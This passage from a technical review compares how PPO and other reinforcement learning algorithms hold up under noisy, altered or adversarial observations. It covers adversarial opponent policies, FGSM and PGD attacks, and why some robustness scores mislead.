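| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

Recurrent agents did worse than non-recurrent agents at low noise and better at high noise, and every difference in the table was statistically significant. On CartPole, noise made little difference to the recurrent agents, which earned about 270 without noise and about 290 at the highest level, but they had never learned the task well. Rodić trained them with different settings, including shorter batches and more passes over each batch, so the results don't isolate the effect of memory.

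Training with noise helped more clearly on Highway, where agents trained this way kept a return of about 18 at the highest noise level, compared with 10 for standard PPO. The CartPole results are harder to use because the thesis reports them inconsistently. It gives the standard deviation of the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. It also ranks the recurrent agent as the most robust on CartPole in its results section, but the agent trained with noise as the most robust in its conclusion.

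### Changes of appearance

A policy that receives images can fail when the scene looks different, even if every object is in its usual place. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made simple changes to the screens of five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, a change of perspective, and compression artefacts. Korkmaz compared these with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action.

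Korkmaz measured damage as the share of the gap between the agent's normal score and the game's lowest score. In *JamesBond*, the attack removed 45% of that gap, while shifting the screen by one pixel removed 87%. In *Pong*, the attack and a rotation of 3 degrees both removed about 99%. Across the five games, most simple changes did about as much damage as the attack or more. These changes required no knowledge of the policy, but Korkmaz set their strength separately for each game. The results therefore show that small natural changes can ruin a policy, but they don't measure how often ordinary faults would do so.

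Korkmaz then tested agents trained with either of two robust training methods, the version of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method for DQN-type agents and RADIAL, which penalises overlap between the possible values of good and bad actions under perturbation. On *BankHeist* and *Pong*, nearly every change at the original strengths removed between 88% and 100% of the score gap, with or without robust training. The main exception was blur, which in *BankHeist* removed 98% of the gap for an ordinary agent but less than 1% for one trained with Zhang and colleagues' method.

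A test in which every agent collapses can't show which is more fragile. Korkmaz's evidence that robust training made agents more fragile comes from tests that varied the strength of the changes to the input. Over one range of brightness, the robustly trained agent failed almost completely while the ordinary agent was nearly unaffected.

This is compatible with real resistance to small perturbations. Robust training of this kind covers changes of at most ε to each pixel. Shifting the screen by one pixel turns pixels at the edge of a white ball from white to black, a change far larger than a typical ε. Korkmaz also found that the attack mainly added fine detail to the image, while changes in brightness and perspective affected broad patterns, so training against the attack may not help with those changes.

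The agents in these results used Double DQN, a variant of the value-based algorithm DQN. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on PPO from a two-dimensional platform game in which one visual feature can be changed at a time while the physics and rewards stay the same. The paper proves that, for a policy without memory, such a change has exactly the same effect as replacing the policy. Suppose an agent at the edge of a gap jumps with probability 0.9 against a black background and 0.3 against a purple one. Changing the background from black to purple has the same effect on its return as keeping the background black and swapping in a policy that jumps there with probability 0.3.

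The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test conditions. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents with image-processing networks for 25 million steps. An agent succeeded if it travelled nearly the full length of the course.

| Feature changed | Success, training conditions | Success, changed conditions | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image filters | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
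| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Platform colour | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Under the filters, agents still covered most of the distance but rarely finished. A policy that always runs right and jumps, whatever is on the screen, succeeded 59% of the time, so the trained agents would have succeeded more often if they had ignored the altered images and done the same. But constant jumping lowers the return, which was about −5,000 for that policy, far below the trained agents' average of about −650 under the filters.

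The effects vary widely within each group, which the averages don't show. Seven distracting shapes identical to the agent cut its success by 92%, while a crowd of other characters had no effect. Strong Gaussian noise in the pixels cut success by 86%, and reversing the hues cut it by 99%.

Agents trained on more varied backgrounds lost much less of their success on unfamiliar ones. Those trained only on a black background lost 92% of their success on a purple one, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% on three new colours. Agents trained on one background picture lost about 10% on a different picture, and those trained on three pictures lost nothing.

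These figures come from one simple game, and Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial run with PPO, so the averages don't estimate how a typical visual change affects a typical PPO agent. They also recorded each agent's best result at any point in training, so an engineer who had to choose one version of the agent without knowing the new conditions would probably get a lower success rate.

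All these tests used frozen policies, but Wibowo and colleagues let PPO keep learning in a grid world after shifting its view by one cell in each direction. Its success rate dipped slightly, then returned close to that of an agent with an unshifted view. This is evidence that PPO can adapt to a changed observation if it keeps learning.

### Opponents that win by moving strangely

An agent that shares an environment with others observes their bodies, so their behaviour is part of its input. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether one agent could exploit this to defeat another in two-player games between simulated robots. Another research group had trained the victim agents with PPO by having them play against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps.

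Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used PPO to train an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary didn't have the victim's weights. It received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

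To check that the victim was losing because it could see the adversary's position, the researchers replaced that part of its observation with a fixed, typical value. The "masked" victim won 99% of its games against the same adversary. It did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%, so information about the opponent was useful in ordinary play.

Most of these PPO victims could cope with unusual observations that nobody had selected to confuse them, so strangeness alone did not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp also looked unlike a normal player, but they won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in the sumo games. They won 30–50% in *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shoot-out.

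The researchers also recorded the activity of the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to activity from games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how likely the activity against other opponents was. Activity against the adversary was the least likely, but activity against a random opponent was only slightly more likely. Since the random opponent nearly always lost, unfamiliar network activity alone can't make a victim fail.

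The attack had limits. In *Sumo Humans*, a player loses by falling, so the adversary had to stay upright. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring and won 88% of games against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, which was worse than normal opponents did. The attack also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attributed this to the adversary controlling fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 joint positions instead of 24. Another possible explanation is that four-legged robots are harder to topple.

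Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had. Unlike the first, it relied on physical contact, lying down and tripping the runner.

### A bystander who should not matter

In a game, an opponent's position matters, so a victim has good reason to respond to it. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO agents on a task where the other agent's position was irrelevant. A robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robot observed a short list of exact positions and the number of boxes each agent held, so misread images could not explain its failures.

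Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and all five then earned close to the maximum return of 6. For each robot, they also used PPO to train three human adversaries, who could influence the robot only by where they walked. Average returns fell by up to 126%. The drop could exceed 100% because the robot received a small penalty for every step it took to finish, which could make its return negative. In a typical failure, the human loitered in a corner, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until the episode ended.

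An adversary trained against one robot often worked against another. For example, one trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's return by 6.05 points. An attacker might therefore succeed without access to the target.

The simplest way for a network to ignore an input is to set all the weights on it to zero. Lim and Soh tracked the total size of the weights on each input during training, and the total for the human's position did not go to zero. A simplified example shows why training might leave these weights in place. Suppose a policy's score includes 0.5 × h, where h is the human's position, and h stays between 4 and 5 throughout training. This term is always between 2 and 2.5, so a constant elsewhere in the network can cancel most of it. The weight then has little effect during training and may not shrink. If the human later walks to h = 10, the term jumps to 5 and may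 change the robot's action.

On this account, letting the human wander more widely during training should fix the problem. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who kept going in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, which took the human through much more of the available space. The adversaries had almost no effect on these robots, and average returns stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 for every pairing of robot and adversary.

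Yet the weights on the human's position did not go to zero. Large input weights are therefore a poor sign of vulnerability, because later layers can cancel an input's effect. Lim and Soh suspected that the robots had learned to respond correctly to the human's position across the whole space, but they did not test this. They also left open whether the original weakness came from PPO or from neural-network policies in general, since they trained every agent with PPO.

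### Resistance to noise and resistance to attacks

A policy that fails a random-noise test is also vulnerable to attacks of the same size. An attacker could choose to add the same noise, so the policy's worst-case return can't be higher than its average return under that noise. But a policy can pass a noise test and still be vulnerable to attacks. In Li, Lv and colleagues' tests, an Ant policy lost 1% of its return to random noise and 158% to a learned attack with the same budget.

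For a linear policy with n inputs and weights of equal size w, uniform noise between −ε and ε changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of εw√(n/3). An attack within the same range can change it by εwn, which is √(3n) times as much. This ratio is about 7 for HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, 18 for Ant's 111, and 291 for the 28,224 pixel values of an Atari agent. An attack on the Atari agent could therefore match the typical effect of noise with changes to each input almost 300 times smaller. Real policies are not linear, and their errors build up over an episode, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

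Even a crude attacker can choose perturbations that do more harm than random noise. Gu and colleagues described the Ant task to a large language model, gave it the current state and reward, and had it produce a false observation at intervals during the episode. They limited its changes to between 0.2 and 0.8. The language model had no access to the policy's gradients and had not been trained against it, yet PPO's return fell further than under random noise drawn uniformly from the same range.

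## Is PPO more or less fragile than other algorithms?

PPO policies can lose most of their return to small perturbations. To show whether PPO is more fragile than other algorithms, a study has to test policies trained with each algorithm on the same tasks and perturbations. Several studies have done this, and together they don't support a general ranking. PPO often ranks near the middle, but its position depends on the task, the perturbation and how researchers measure the loss of return.

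### DQN against TRPO and A3C

TRPO, A3C and PPO are policy-gradient algorithms, which, unlike DQN, directly adjust a policy's action probabilities. The belief that policy-gradient agents are more robust goes back to 2017 experiments in which Huang and colleagues trained TRPO, A3C and DQN agents on four Atari games (*Chopper Command*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*). All the agents had the same network architecture, and the attacker perturbed their input images with FGSM.

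Every algorithm produced vulnerable agents. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so storing the image in that format would erase the change. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to l-infinity perturbations in *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. Huang and colleagues concluded that TRPO and A3C agents "seem to be more resistant".

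Huang and colleagues ran their study before PPO existed, and their evidence on the other three algorithms was thin. They trained five agents for each game and algorithm, then kept at most the best three. For A3C on *Seaquest*, only one agent was good enough. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

The DQN agents also took the highest-valued action every time, while the TRPO and A3C policies were stochastic. A small perturbation can switch a deterministic agent's action but only shifts a stochastic policy's probabilities, so some of DQN's apparent weakness could come from how it chooses actions rather than from what its network learned. Having the TRPO and A3C agents always take their most likely action would separate the two explanations.

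Later results from *Pong* give no sign that PPO inherited any special resistance. Sun and colleagues' PPO agent got the lowest possible score under PGD with a budget of 1/255, as did a DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues reported on in 2020. Because both agents got the minimum score, these results don't show which is more robust. Smaller budgets might reveal a difference, as they did in 2017.

### Simple perturbations in five robot tasks

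In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) made the broadest comparison that includes PPO. They trained policies with PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper, using the same software library for all five algorithms and no robust training. They ran each experiment with six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed.

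Their first set of attacks needed no access to the policy's weights. Each attack perturbed either the observations or the actions, using a fixed rule for the size and direction of the change. One rule moves every number toward the opposite sign by a percentage of its size. With a budget of 50%, it turns an observation of (0.4, −0.8) into (0.2, −0.4), while the same-sign rule turns it into (0.6, −1.2). Other rules picked one random direction for all the numbers or a separate direction for each.

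Moving numbers toward the opposite sign generally did the most damage, and exaggerating them did the least. Perturbing observations was at least as harmful as perturbing actions at budgets of 25% and 50%. Beyond that, the damage from observation perturbations levelled off, while larger action perturbations kept lowering the return. One reason may be that at 100%, the opposite-sign rule turns every observation into zeros, so the policy receives no information about the state and a larger budget can't remove any more.

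TD3 and SAC were the most robust at every budget, and DDPG did worst overall. PPO was in between, and Liu and colleagues describe it as having some robustness and medium sensitivity. They defined sensitivity as the total change in the loss as the budget rises from 5% to 50% in steps. A policy that loses 80% at the smallest budget and stays there therefore has a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean a policy is robust.

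Liu and colleagues based the ranking on the total percentage loss from all the attacks, including those on actions, so it doesn't isolate robustness to false observations. A policy that tolerates weak motor commands but not wrong sensor readings could still score well.

### The influence of Ant

When Ant was excluded from the totals, TRPO replaced DDPG as the most vulnerable algorithm. A very large loss on one task can change a ranking this way. For example, if one algorithm loses 40% on four tasks and 400% on the fifth, while another loses 60% on all five, the first has the higher average loss (112% versus 60%) even though it did better on four tasks.

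Percentage losses can exceed 100% on Ant because returns can be negative, and the same loss in points is a larger percentage when the natural return is small. Zhang and colleagues' DDPG agent earned only 1,487 on Ant without an attack, whereas PPO agents in other papers earned more than 5,000. A loss of 1,000 points would be 67% for that DDPG agent and less than 20% for a PPO agent that starts above 5,000. DDPG's poor ranking may therefore partly reflect how badly it had learned the task.

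For most of the algorithms, attacks that moved Ant's motor commands toward the opposite sign raised the return, while attacks that exaggerated the commands were among the most harmful. If weakening every command improves the result, the policy was probably using too much force. Liu and colleagues also suspected that their agents had not reached the best possible policies. They suggested that Ant responds differently because it moves in three dimensions, while the other four robots move in a plane.

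Ant's observations are also unusual because most of their values are zero. A perturbation proportional to each value leaves the zeros unchanged, so it changes only a small part of the input, whereas uniform noise changes all 111 values. Two tests that both use "simple noise" on Ant can therefore be very different, which matters for SAC's results below.

### FGSM and PGD on the same policies

Liu and colleagues then attacked the policies' observations with FGSM and with 25 steps of PGD. Most of the algorithms now lost similar amounts of performance. DDPG and TD3 lost the most, although the gap narrowed when Ant was left out. PPO was among those that lost less.

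TD3 was one of the two best algorithms under simple perturbations but one of the two worst under white-box observation attacks. However, the paper's summary ranks TD3 as the most robust algorithm under both kinds of attack. This contradiction may arise because the summary score for white-box attacks also includes an attack on actions. Small versions of that attack shifted TD3's average by almost 100 percentage points, mainly because of Ant. The separate FGSM and PGD results are the relevant ones for false observations.

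SAC was not especially sensitive to FGSM or PGD attacks on its observations, but even a small white-box attack on its actions greatly reduced its performance, whether or not the Ant environment was included. An algorithm's rank under action attacks is therefore a poor guide to its rank under observation attacks.

The white-box attacks may not have been equally strong against every algorithm. Liu and colleagues computed each attack's gradient from the loss that trains the policy network. In DDPG and TD3, that loss comes from the learned action value Q, so its gradient carries information about which actions will earn less reward, whereas PPO's loss contains only advantage estimates for actions the agent has already taken. This difference may be why DDPG and TD3 lost more, but it can't be the whole explanation, since SAC's policy loss also contains Q and SAC was not among the most sensitive.

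### PPO and DDPG

The attacks are more closely matched in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, which used the same five attacks on PPO and DDPG agents. One of them, robust Sarsa (RS), doesn't need a Q function from the policy's training. The PPO and DDPG experiments share two tasks with the same l-infinity budgets.

| Task and budget | Algorithm | No attack | Strongest attack | Loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
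| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 733 | 77% |
| Hopper, 0.075 | DDPG | 3,302 | 606 | 82% |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 80% |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | DDPG | 1,870 | 790 | 58% |

On Hopper, the two agents started with about the same return, and PPO kept slightly more of it. On Walker2d, DDPG lost a smaller share of its return but started much lower, and PPO still had the higher average return under attack. That 124-point gap could easily be chance, because DDPG's return varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 985.

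Each row describes a single agent. Each DDPG agent was the median of 11 training runs, ranked by return under the strongest attack. A different pair of agents could reverse a difference as small as the one on Hopper. The paper also tested DDPG on Ant, but those results can't be compared directly with most PPO results on Ant because they use a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.15.

DDPG is also less useful as a comparison for PPO because it performs poorly even without perturbations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, the 2025 paper on SAC, excluded DDPG because it did not perform adequately on the four standard robot tasks.

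### PPO and SAC

That 2025 paper tests standard PPO and SAC against nearly the same attacks, including two kinds of learned adversary, SA-RL and PA-AD, each trained once with PPO and once with SAC. For each algorithm and task, the paper reports results for the agent from the median training run, tested over 20 episodes. The table gives average returns without an attack, with uniform random noise, and under the most damaging attack.

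| Task and budget | Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,018 | 3,122 | 871 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SAC | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 3,895 | 3,953 | 540 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SAC | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5,628 | 5,586 | −404 |
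| Ant, 0.15 | SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 |

SAC was far more robust than PPO on Hopper, where the strongest attack removed only 7% of SAC's return but 71% of PPO's. PPO was clearly more robust on Ant. On HalfCheetah, both agents' returns ended slightly below zero, and on Walker2d, the gap between the agents was smaller than the uncertainty from testing only 20 episodes.

Random noise barely affected PPO on any task, but it removed 42% of SAC's return on HalfCheetah and 85% on Ant. SAC still earned more than PPO on HalfCheetah under noise, because its return without noise was almost twice as high. An engineer who values predictable performance over the highest return might still choose PPO there.

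The collapse on Ant conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that SAC performs well under simple perturbations. Their results combined several perturbation rules for observations and actions, some of which left the many zeros in Ant's observations unchanged. Uniform noise of up to 0.15 changes every input, including those that hardly varied in training. This difference could explain the disagreement, but the two studies also trained SAC with different programs, and neither tested the other's policies.

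The PGD attack also differed between the two algorithms, minimising Q against SAC but V against PPO. On Hopper, PPO's return rose from 3,018 without an attack to 3,569 under this one, so the attack is a poor way to rank the two algorithms. The learned adversaries need neither Q nor V from the policy's training, and they produced the lowest return for both algorithms on all four tasks.

Standard PPO also trained for many more steps than SAC, with 5 million on three of the tasks and 10 million on Ant, compared with 0.5 to 3 million for SAC. Equal step counts would not have been fairer, because SAC needs fewer steps to learn, but it is unclear from this design how much of the difference comes from training length.

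### Twin critics, entropy and target smoothing

Liu and colleagues proposed three reasons why SAC and TD3 might be robust. Both algorithms train two Q functions and use the lower estimate, which makes them less likely to overvalue an action. SAC also rewards entropy, or randomness in its actions. TD3 uses target policy smoothing, which adds a little noise to the next action when calculating the value that the Q functions are trained to predict. Liu and colleagues saw the entropy reward and the smoothing as indirect forms of training with perturbations, but they did not test any of the three explanations.

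Twin Q functions could explain only some of the differences in robustness. SAC and TD3 have them, and DDPG, which does not, did worst under simple perturbations. But TD3 did as badly as DDPG under white-box observation attacks, and SAC did badly under random noise on Ant. The trained policy doesn't use the Q functions, so they could make it more robust only by changing which policy the algorithm learns.

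The argument for entropy is that an agent rewarded for acting randomly visits more varied states and learns to recover from imprecise actions. The 2025 SAC paper cites a proof by Eysenbach and Levine that this training makes a policy robust to changes in dynamics and rewards. The paper suggests that a perturbed observation could count as a change in the dynamics the agent perceives. However, the true dynamics stay the same and the agent can't tell which observations are false, so the proof doesn't directly guarantee robustness to perturbed observations.

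Some evidence points the other way. *ARCUS-H*, a set of test results published on a Hugging Face forum, reports that SAC policies collapsed at a rate of 92.5% under observation noise, compared with 61.0% for TD3 in the same environments and with the same training budget. It attributes SAC's higher rate to its entropy objective. A forum post is weak evidence, and SAC and TD3 differ in more than entropy, since TD3 trains a deterministic policy and smooths its targets. Still, the result shows that the entropy objective can be used to explain both robustness and fragility.

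Target smoothing averages Q-values over nearby actions, which lowers the estimate for an action that is much better than its neighbors. For example, if Q is 100 for one action but only 20 for slightly stronger and weaker versions of it, smoothing makes TD3 less likely to choose that action. The policy may then learn actions that still work when they are slightly off. This should help with small action errors, whether they come from the motors or from a slightly wrong observation. It doesn't stop a small change in the observation from causing a large change in the action, which is what FGSM and PGD search for. TD3's good results under simple perturbations and poor results under white-box attacks are consistent with this explanation.

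A proper test of the three ideas would start with DDPG and add one feature at a time. Comparing whole algorithms can't isolate the effect of each feature, because TD3 changes several features of DDPG at once.

### When robust training outweighs the algorithm

The 2025 SAC paper also compared robust versions of PPO and SAC. One version, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, penalizes the policy when a small change in the observation changes its action. The others use several kinds of adversary or worst-case estimate during training. Two of these, the paper's own VALT methods, train SAC against harmful observations that its Q function helps find, without training a separate adversary by reinforcement learning.

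The table gives each version's lowest average return across all the attacks. The last two columns show the best result from the four robust versions of each algorithm.

| Task | PPO | SAC | PPO with penalty | SAC with penalty | Best robust PPO | Best robust SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | −128 | −51 | 2,839 | 2,026 | 3,504 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 871 | 2,979 | 1,528 | 2,947 | 1,806 | 3,212 |
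| Walker2d | 540 | 337 | 281 | 5,180 | 3,791 | 5,180 |
| Ant | −404 | −1,953 | 3,196 | 68 | 3,196 | 2,757 |

On HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, choosing a good robust version mattered much more than choosing between PPO and SAC. Replacing standard PPO with standard SAC on HalfCheetah raised the lowest return by 77 points, while the best robust version of PPO raised it by more than 3,600. On Hopper, however, standard SAC did better than any robust version of PPO.

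The same penalty didn't consistently favour one algorithm. It worked better with PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, and with SAC on Hopper and Walker2d. The penalty's results with PPO and DDPG were also mixed in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments. With the better of two ways of computing the penalty, DDPG kept 1,609 points on Hopper and PPO kept 1,403, but on Walker2d PPO kept 2,468 and DDPG kept 1,986.

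The best robust SAC beat the best robust PPO on three of the four tasks. This is some evidence for SAC as a base for robust training, but the paper was written to present new SAC methods, and its own researchers tuned the SAC programs. Picking the best of four versions after seeing the results also makes both algorithms look better than they would if one version had been chosen in advance.

The ranking also depended on the choice of attacker. On Walker2d, PPO with the penalty kept about 4,000 points against learned adversaries trained with PPO, but fewer than 300 against those trained with SAC. A tester who used only the PPO-trained adversaries would have judged it one of the more robust policies. Testing only with adversaries trained by a single algorithm can therefore distort a comparison between base algorithms.

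### Different leaders for different changes

RobustRLlib, the October 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests whether a policy that handles one kind of change also handles others. The researchers trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies and tested them for 20 episodes per condition. One part of the study covers 44 isolated changes on Hopper, with the same 22 settings for methods that learn by interacting with the environment and methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Five of these settings perturb observations, three with random noise and two with the MAD attack at budgets of 0.02 and 0.05.

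Among the methods that interact with the environment, ATLA-SA-PPO did best when observations or actions changed. This version of PPO has a memory and trains with both a learned adversary and the penalty described above. DR-SAC, which trains SAC with varying physical parameters, did best when the dynamics changed or actions arrived late. Chen and colleagues plot the scores of standard PPO and SAC but do not tabulate them, and their written findings concern the leading methods.

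ATLA-SA-PPO's lead does not show that PPO is a better base than SAC for handling false observations. The library has two PPO methods that train against observation perturbations in the live environment, but none for SAC. It doesn't include VALT or SAC with the penalty. ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for standard PPO and 1 million for SAC. Chen and colleagues chose these lengths to follow common practice and ATLA's original settings. They note that more steps don't necessarily take more computing time. On Walker2d, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

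The MAD attack, as Chen and colleagues describe it, requires a policy network without memory, but ATLA-SA-PPO's network has memory. They don't explain how they adapted the attack. If the adapted version was weaker, that could explain part of ATLA-SA-PPO's lead in the MAD results.

A larger part of the benchmark varies physical properties such as gravity, body shape and motor strength. Off-policy methods generally scored higher on the walking and running robots in these tests, while on-policy methods did better at steering a point through a maze and driving a car from images. Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards make old data especially useful in the robot tasks, while fresh data may matter more for finding a route to a goal.

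These scores measure a method's return after the change, normalized using two reference returns for each task, rather than the share of its original return that it keeps. SAC's high scores on running tasks could therefore come partly from its higher return before the change.

### The ranking across studies

The next table shows the comparisons side by side. Two other comparisons add little. Behzadan and Hsu's PPO agent ranked between DQN and A2C, but their attacker forced actions in CartPole instead of falsifying observations. The PPO scores in RoAd-RL can't be used to rank PPO against other algorithms.

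| Study | Rivals | Perturbation | PPO's position | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 | DQN, TRPO, A3C | FGSM on Atari images | Not tested | At most three agents per game and algorithm |
| Liu and colleagues, simple attacks | TRPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC | Fixed and random changes to observations and actions | Middle, behind TD3 and SAC | Ant dominates, and the ranking mixes observations with actions |
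| Liu and colleagues, white-box attacks | TRPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC | FGSM and PGD on observations | Similar to most, less sensitive than DDPG and TD3 | The attacker's information differs between algorithms |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | DDPG | Five observation attacks on two shared tasks | Slightly ahead on Hopper, unclear on Walker2d | One agent per algorithm and task |
| *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* | SAC | Noise and learned attacks on four tasks | Behind on Hopper, ahead on Ant, about level on two | One median agent per task, 20 episodes |
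| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | SAC and robust methods | Noise and MAD on Hopper | A robust version of PPO led | No SAC method trained online against false observations |

PPO's results vary widely between papers. At the usual perturbation budget on Hopper, the lowest returns reported for standard PPO range from 79 to 871, a spread more than six times the gap between PPO and DDPG in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On Ant, they range from −3,107 to −404. SAC's return of −1,953 falls inside that range, so PPO's advantage over SAC in the 2025 paper might not hold for another pair of agents. The attacks also differ between papers, which makes a ranking from any one of them even less certain.

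The clearest difference is on Hopper, where SAC's lowest return, 2,979, is more than three times the top of PPO's range. The evidence suggests that PPO is no more fragile than DDPG, which was among the most sensitive algorithms under FGSM and PGD. In the two tasks where the 2020 paper tests both, DDPG had a lower average return under attack than PPO. However, DDPG lost a smaller percentage of its return on Walker2d, where it had performed poorly even without an attack.

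The evidence doesn't support even a limited ranking of the other algorithms against PPO. TD3 did better than PPO under simple perturbations but worse under white-box observation attacks. TRPO was close to PPO in both sets of tests, though it was the most vulnerable algorithm under simple perturbations when Ant was excluded. Huang and colleagues found evidence that DQN is more fragile than TRPO and A3C, but extending that comparison to PPO would require a new test with perturbation budgets small enough to reveal differences between the algorithms.

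## When does a robustness score mislead?

In the RoAd-RL benchmark of June 2026, Mohan and colleagues attacked DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks and divided each agent's score under attack by its score without one, so 1 means no loss. Undefended PPO agents averaged 1.20 over both tasks and all three attacks, compared with 0.92 for DQN and 0.89 for SAC. Neither task provides good evidence about PPO's robustness, even though PPO looks the most robust on these averages and even seems to benefit from the attacks.

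### Scores above the baseline

One task is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing in which the agent observes eight numbers. All the agents trained with Stable-Baselines3's default settings. Over their best 200 training episodes, the DQN agent averaged 273.4 and the PPO agent 122.5. SAC, which needs continuous actions, averaged 286.0 on a version of the task with continuous engine control.

The scores below are normalised areas under the return-budget curve, for budgets from 0 to 0.05. The JSMA attack changes only the two most influential inputs at each iteration.

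| Attack | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.793 | 1.282 | 0.967 |
| PGD | 0.848 | 1.428 | 0.590 |
| JSMA | 0.920 | 1.471 | 0.802 |

Mohan and colleagues warn that the PPO scores do not show genuine robustness. The agent performed little better than a random one, and they suggest that small perturbations acted as noise that sometimes improved its return. A policy that has learned bad actions can get a higher return when an attacker makes it take different ones.

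The benchmark's results with defences suggest that the PPO baseline was low. With a defence that clips unusual observations, the PPO agent scored about −16.6. If it had earned 122.5 without an attack, that score would mean an average return of about −2,030, whereas DQN's lowest score corresponds to about −550. A baseline of around 20 is more plausible, because −16.6 would then mean a return of about −330. On that baseline, a score of 1.47 is a gain of only 9 points, in a task where DQN averaged more than 270 in training.

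A robustness score means little when the policy's return without an attack is close to zero. A reader should first compare that return with a random policy's return and with a known good result for the task.

### Scores of exactly 1.000

The other task is Highway, where the agent observes 25 numbers describing its own car and the cars nearby. PPO scored 1.000 under every attack, undefended and with each of the six defences reported.

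A likely explanation, inferred only from the scores, is that the policy does almost the same thing whatever it observes. For example, a car that always slows down may rarely hit the car in front, and false observations cannot change its behaviour. The benchmark also sets each episode's random seed with a fixed formula, so a policy whose actions never change would repeat the same episodes and earn exactly the same return.

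The defences support this explanation because they also alter observations, sometimes drastically. One defence, which replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones, cut SAC's Highway scores to between 0.15 and 0.17. A PPO policy that relied on its observations should have shown at least a small effect. Weak gradients can't be the whole explanation, since the defences don't use gradients. A programming fault that kept altered observations from reaching the policy could also produce these scores. A simple check is to give the policy observations from unrelated episodes and count how many of its actions change.

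Theory also predicts that a policy that ignores its input will pass any observation test. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) derived a limit on the harm from one perturbed observation. The limit is proportional to L × ε, where L bounds how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its input and ε is the maximum size of the perturbation. A constant policy has L = 0, so perturbing its observations has no effect.

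Such a policy isn't necessarily useless. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built a controller that moves each joint of a simulated robot along a sine wave:

target position = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

The phase θ advances at one speed for half of each cycle and at another for the other half. An optimiser chooses these speeds along with a, b and φ. The controller sets its targets without using any observations, yet across five MuJoCo tasks it performed about as well as PPO agents trained for a million steps.

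Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one sensor, or made it report a constant value. PPO was among the most robust of the learned policies but still lost performance, while the sine-wave controller was unaffected. Pushing the robots did affect the sine-wave controller, but a test that used only false observations would have given it a perfect score.

Ignoring an input makes a policy perform worse when the input matters. When Gleave and colleagues prevented the runner from seeing its opponent, it was almost immune to the adversarial blocker but lost more often to a normal one.

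### Relative and absolute loss

The robustness ranking of two policies that both perform their task can also reverse depending on how a tester measures the drop in performance. Li and colleagues compared standard PPO on HalfCheetah with a version of PPO trained against the strongest adversary it could find, and measured robustness by the relative drop.

| Test or measure | Standard PPO | Adversarially trained PPO |
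|---|---:|---:|
| Return, no attack | 5,048 | 1,412 |
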